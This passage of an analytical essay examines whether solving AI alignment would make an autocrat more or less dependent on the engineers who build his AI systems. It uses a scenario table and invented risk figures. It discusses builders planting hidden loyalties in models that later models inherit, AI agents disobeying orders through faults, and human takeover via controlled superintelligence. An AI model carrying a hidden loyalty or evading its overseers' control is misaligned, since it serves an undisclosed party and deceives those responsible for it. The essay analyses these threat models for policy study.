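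|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | People | Many engineers, who keep finding and correcting faults | The engineers, if enough of them act together. The agents may also refuse, but unpredictably |
| Unsolved | AI | A few supervisors, and AI systems whose aims nobody can confirm | The supervisors, if he can't replace them. The AI systems may disobey without anyone having decided that they should |
| Solved | People | The engineers who choose the model's aims | The engineers, until they hand over a finished model. Afterwards, the model itself if they trained it to refuse |
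| Solved | AI | Whoever instructs the AI systems that build the next model | That person. If it is the ruler himself, perhaps nobody inside the state |

The present is closest to the top row. Engineers have to keep correcting behavior that nobody intended, such as Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, so a ruler can't dismiss them once they deliver a model. But these faults won't reliably protect his subjects, because a model that unexpectedly refuses to arrest a protester might also unexpectedly refuse to pay a pension.

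If AI takes over development while alignment is still unsolved, the ruler could lose control without anyone else gaining it. Human engineers who refuse an order can tell him what they object to and return to work if he gives way. But if a fault makes thousands of agents ignore his orders, he can't get them to obey by making concessions, and the few remaining supervisors may not know how to correct the fault.

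If alignment were solved, the AI agents would be more useful to the ruler and he would have less need for constant repairs. Engineers would have most of their influence before they handed over the model's weights. They could use it to train the agents to permanently refuse certain orders, such as firing on crowds, and this refusal would be as reliable as the agents' other trained behavior. The ruler could have it removed later if he found other people, or AI systems, able to retrain the model.

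A ruler who personally directed aligned AI systems that could build their own successors would come closest to escaping his dependence on builders. He would still need chips and electricity, and someone else would have built the first of those systems. If its maker had given it a hidden loyalty, every later model might inherit it, and the ruler would be serving someone else without knowing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a separate danger from takeover by misaligned AI. It recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties, but an autocrat would have little reason to accept either measure.

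So better alignment would not necessarily make a ruler safer. Suppose unreliable agents have a 6 percent chance of malfunctioning badly enough to bring him down, and solving alignment cuts this to 0.5 percent. Suppose a builder who tries to plant a hidden loyalty has a 30 percent chance of success before alignment is solved and a 95 percent chance afterward. If there is a 5 percent chance that a builder tries, solving alignment lowers the sum of the two risks from 7.5 percent to about 5.3 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance, it raises the sum from 9 to 10 percent.

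With these invented numbers, the ruler benefits only if the chance of an attempt is below about 8.5 percent. That chance might rise once alignment is solved, because builders would be more confident that an attempt would work. Better methods of checking a model's aims would help the ruler, but he would need enough access to use them and someone he trusted to interpret the results.

### Whether unreliable agents would hold a ruler back

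The difficulty of alignment might reassure some people. If nobody can make AI agents reliable, a cautious ruler will not put his guards or police under them, and will have to keep human officials who can refuse him. This argument is plausible for the palace guard, since a faulty guard could kill the ruler.

It is much weaker for agents whose mistakes harm other people. If a surveillance agent marks one innocent person in twenty as a dissident, the ruler may not care, and may even think the extra fear useful. He might also accept a danger to himself to escape a greater one. If his human guards have a 5 percent chance of overthrowing him in a given year and faulty AI guards have a 3 percent chance of causing his fall, he is safer with the faulty ones, even if their errors kill a hundred bystanders a year.

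Unreliability can restrain a ruler only if he knows about it. Suppose the AI guards' true risk is 8 percent, but their engineers, who are afraid of being blamed, report 1 percent. He will replace his human guards and be worse off. The faults could eventually end his rule, but by then his subjects would have lived for years under agents whose unreliability was supposed to deter him from using them.

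Recent behaviour in the United States gives this objection some support. The Department of War kept demanding all lawful uses of Claude after Amodei warned that it was too unreliable for lethal decisions, though this does not prove that the department would have used it for them. Anthropic has also kept releasing models while warning about the pace of development. Tech Trenches notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown.

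Some evidence points the other way. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's own documents establish both the original date and the delay. Even if the company did wait, it only postponed the model. A ruler who feared a coup this month would find it harder to wait six weeks.

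### Bargains made before builders become replaceable

Builders who expect AI to replace them have a reason to use their influence early. Suppose a strike by a ruler's engineers would do him 50 units of harm today but only 5 in three years, when AI can do most of their work. They demand that his AI police agents never arrest judges, a limit that would do him 20 units of harm. He is better off agreeing now and breaking the promise once a strike would harm him less than keeping it. An autocracy has no independent court to hold him to the promise, so engineers who expect him to break it may not think it worth a strike.

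They could ask for something he would find harder to take back, such as leaving some of the chips under the control of people he does not command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. An engineer who didn't trust any agreement might plant a hidden loyalty while he still had access, or emigrate while other countries still wanted his skills.

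The ruler would want to know when he could safely break his promises. He could run a trial in which AI agents maintained part of the system without help, but he would need someone to design the trial and judge the result. The best qualified people would be the engineers, whose jobs, and perhaps lives, would depend on the trial failing.
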